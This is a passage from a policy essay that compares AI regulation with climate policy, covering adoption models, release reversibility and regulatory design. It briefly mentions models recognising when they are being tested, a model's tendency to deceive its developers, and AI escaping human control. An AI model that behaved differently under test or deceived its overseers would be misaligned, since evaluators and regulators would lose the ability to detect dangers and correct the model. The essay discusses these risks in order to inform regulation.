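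In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) changed the assumption about learning by setting the chance of noticing harm equal to the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is dangerous, does damage of 4. If the probability that it is dangerous is 25%, the average gain per period is 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0, so a government that could not learn whether AI is dangerous would have no reason to favor either adopting it or leaving it alone.

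If using AI reveals whether it is dangerous and the government can withdraw it afterwards, the government should adopt AI everywhere at once. It then breaks even on average in the first period and keeps AI in the second only if AI is safe. If the government cannot withdraw AI, the best first step is to adopt it in half of the economy, because adopting it everywhere would carry any harm into the second period, and the government cannot learn whether AI is safe without using it somewhere.

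In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that a limited trial can reveal a system's dangers before release. The regulator decides whether a system needs a trial, then releases or withdraws it based on the result. A tax on harm does worse than this approach in their model because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes.

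| Model | How people learn of the danger | Best first step |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes | Wait, then adopt slowly, leaving the most dangerous uses until last |
| Gans, if AI can be withdrawn | People use AI | Adopt quickly |
| Gans, if it cannot | People use AI | Adopt in part |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited trial | Test, then release or withdraw |

The models reach different conclusions because they differ on the most important assumption, how people find out about harm. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems early in 2026, so it is too late to wait 18 years. But Acemoglu and Lensman's advice on the order of adoption still applies. Private firms bear only part of the damage they may cause, so they adopt too fast and sometimes in the wrong order. In the model, barring the most harmful uses until a set date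 works better than not regulating. Medical regulators already do roughly this, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite them as one reason AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

### Where AI differs from climate

AI companies can test a new model in weeks, whereas thirty years of research barely narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. Fast feedback favours a light start, because a government can soon correct it. But *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, points out that scientists can measure warming objectively, and nobody can yet do that for AI capabilities or risks. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. Fast feedback also helps only those who can act on it quickly. A company or a regulator with delegated powers can change a rule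 in months, but the EU's high-risk duties will apply more than three years after the AI Act came into force, if the EU doesn't move the dates again. The speed of AI is therefore a reason for a firmer first step when rules need new legislation.

Warming does a little more harm with each tenth of a degree. *Second Thoughts* argues that most AI risks are similar, with each gain in ability adding some spam, job losses and crime. The exception is the point at which AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that is. When crossing a limit can't be undone, even a fairly low probability of crossing it justifies strict early action. In Yohe's 1997 study, strict early cuts had the lower expected cost once there was about an 11% chance that strict limits would prove right. Anyone who gives loss of control a similar chance should want a firm first step against that risk, while there is more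 time to deal with the gradual harms.

The number of actors also favours a firmer start, at least for the most capable models, because only a small group of companies build them, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI as involving more diverse actors than climate change does, which is true of the people who use AI. A government can regulate a dozen companies without making the public pay a direct charge, as a carbon price on fuel does. Canada kept its carbon price on large factories when it scrapped the one on fuel. The advantage of having few companies to regulate shrinks as cheaper models catch up.

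*The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as an example of successful international cooperation and suggests that AI governance could use similar approaches. The treaty had clear scientific agreement, known substitutes and money for developing countries, but AI does not yet have the agreement or the substitutes. *Second Thoughts* expresses doubt that safe AI will ever become cheaper than unsafe AI, the way solar power has become cheaper than coal.

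Whether a company can undo a release depends on how it releases the model. If it hosts the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off, and the harm largely stops. CO2, however, stays in the air after a power station closes. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can copy them. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. Gans's results therefore suggest starting with light restrictions on hosted models and more caution about open weights. But hosted models can also become hard to give up. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which teachers might be unable to remove even after learning that they harm students.

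Slowing AI has greater drawbacks than making small emissions cuts, which were almost free in Nordhaus's 1992 model. It could delay new medicines and faster growth. Gans cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. This is a reason not to hold back useful systems without good cause, but it is a weak argument against tests and incident reports, which are far less burdensome. *Second Thoughts* predicts that AI safety measures will cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy systems.

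A country that taxed carbon alone risked losing some factories, and an AI company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead. This competition makes strict rules in one place more expensive and less likely to last, and it makes a first step that others share more valuable. But it also makes follow-through less likely, and in the toy example unreliable follow-through nearly doubled the size of the best first step. Europe's 1992 tax is a clear warning against making action depend on what others do, because it was conditional on similar taxes abroad and never began. Some AI companies have set much the same condition by offering to slow down if everyone else does.

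### Designs with a record

People who fear early rules often say that such rules are hard to remove. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) warns that institutions tend to keep rules even when new evidence calls for change. By contrast, *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?*, a paper on catastrophic warming, argues that policy is always reversible. The climate cases include both policies that lasted and policies that were reversed. Europe still gives out free permits that were supposed to be temporary, while Australia soon repealed its carbon price. The policies that lasted were usually ones that an organised group wanted to keep.

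| Design | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Increases on set dates | British Columbia's carbon tax reached C$30 on schedule | The EU postponed its high-risk AI duties six days before the first were due |
| Triggers and judges named in advance | The EU withdraws surplus permits by a published formula | Anthropic named its own trigger, acted as judge and later changed the definition |
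| A default that tightens if nobody acts | The EU's emissions cap falls every year without a vote | Australia's price was due to rise every year until parliament repealed it |
| Groups with a stake in the rule | Permit holders and national treasuries have reason to defend the European market | Rebates won little support for Canada's fuel charge |

A fixed date for stricter rules is easy to check, but with AI it may fall long before or long after the danger. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, proposes that legislators pass laws now whose stricter rules start automatically when AI has certain effects. That could work for effects that statisticians already count, such as job losses, but it would work less well for a model's tendency to deceive its developers. Europe's carbon market combines a cap that falls by date with a reserve that responds to a measured surplus. An AI law could likewise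 start its stricter rules at the trigger or on a set date, whichever came first, so that a missed warning sign would delay them but not cancel them.

A trigger also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold for them. If the policy had required proof of danger, the safeguards would have had to wait. The policy's weakness was that Anthropic could rewrite it, as it did nine months later. A law would be harder to change, and an outside judge would have less to gain than the company would from finding that a model had not crossed the threshold.

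AI rules still lack defenders with money at stake. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, giving an auditing industry a reason to protect the law, but SB 53 has no such requirement. But auditors might also come to defend paperwork that does little for safety, just as European industry defends its free permits.

### Light rules or a firmer first step

The case for starting with light regulation is that AI's risks are hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. A strict rule needs a threshold, and regulators who can't measure danger tend to use something they can measure, such as computing power, which Casper and colleagues accept is often a poor proxy. A badly chosen threshold can hold back useful products and discredit the law.

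Light rules may also last longer. Europe's carbon market survived thirteen years of mostly cheap permits and then became stricter, while Canada abandoned its strict Kyoto target. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which draws on climate policy, recommends rules with regular reviews as the default and warns that strict ones can provoke backlash or evasion. But it treats extreme risks separately, and recommends that regulators specify and plan for them before they appear. Thirteen years would be too long to wait before tightening rules on AI, because the technology changes so fast.

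The case for a firmer first step rests on outcomes that nobody can reverse, chiefly the publication of a dangerous model's weights and the loss of control over an AI system. In those cases, waiting for proof is a mistake because the proof would be the harm itself. A firmer step need not slow AI in general. It could require outside testing before a company publishes the weights of its most capable models, and leave hosted chatbots under lighter rules. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue more broadly that governments should work hard now to keep their options open, since the technology may outpace the law. Governments would build the staff, powers and access to information that a strict rule would need before deciding whether to adopt one.

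This argument is weakest where rivals don't follow. If one country restricts open weights and another publishes models nearly as capable, the restriction only delays access until the second country's release. A firm step can also fail in the legislature or be vetoed. Newsom vetoed one such step, SB 1047, and California went a full year before he signed the lighter law.
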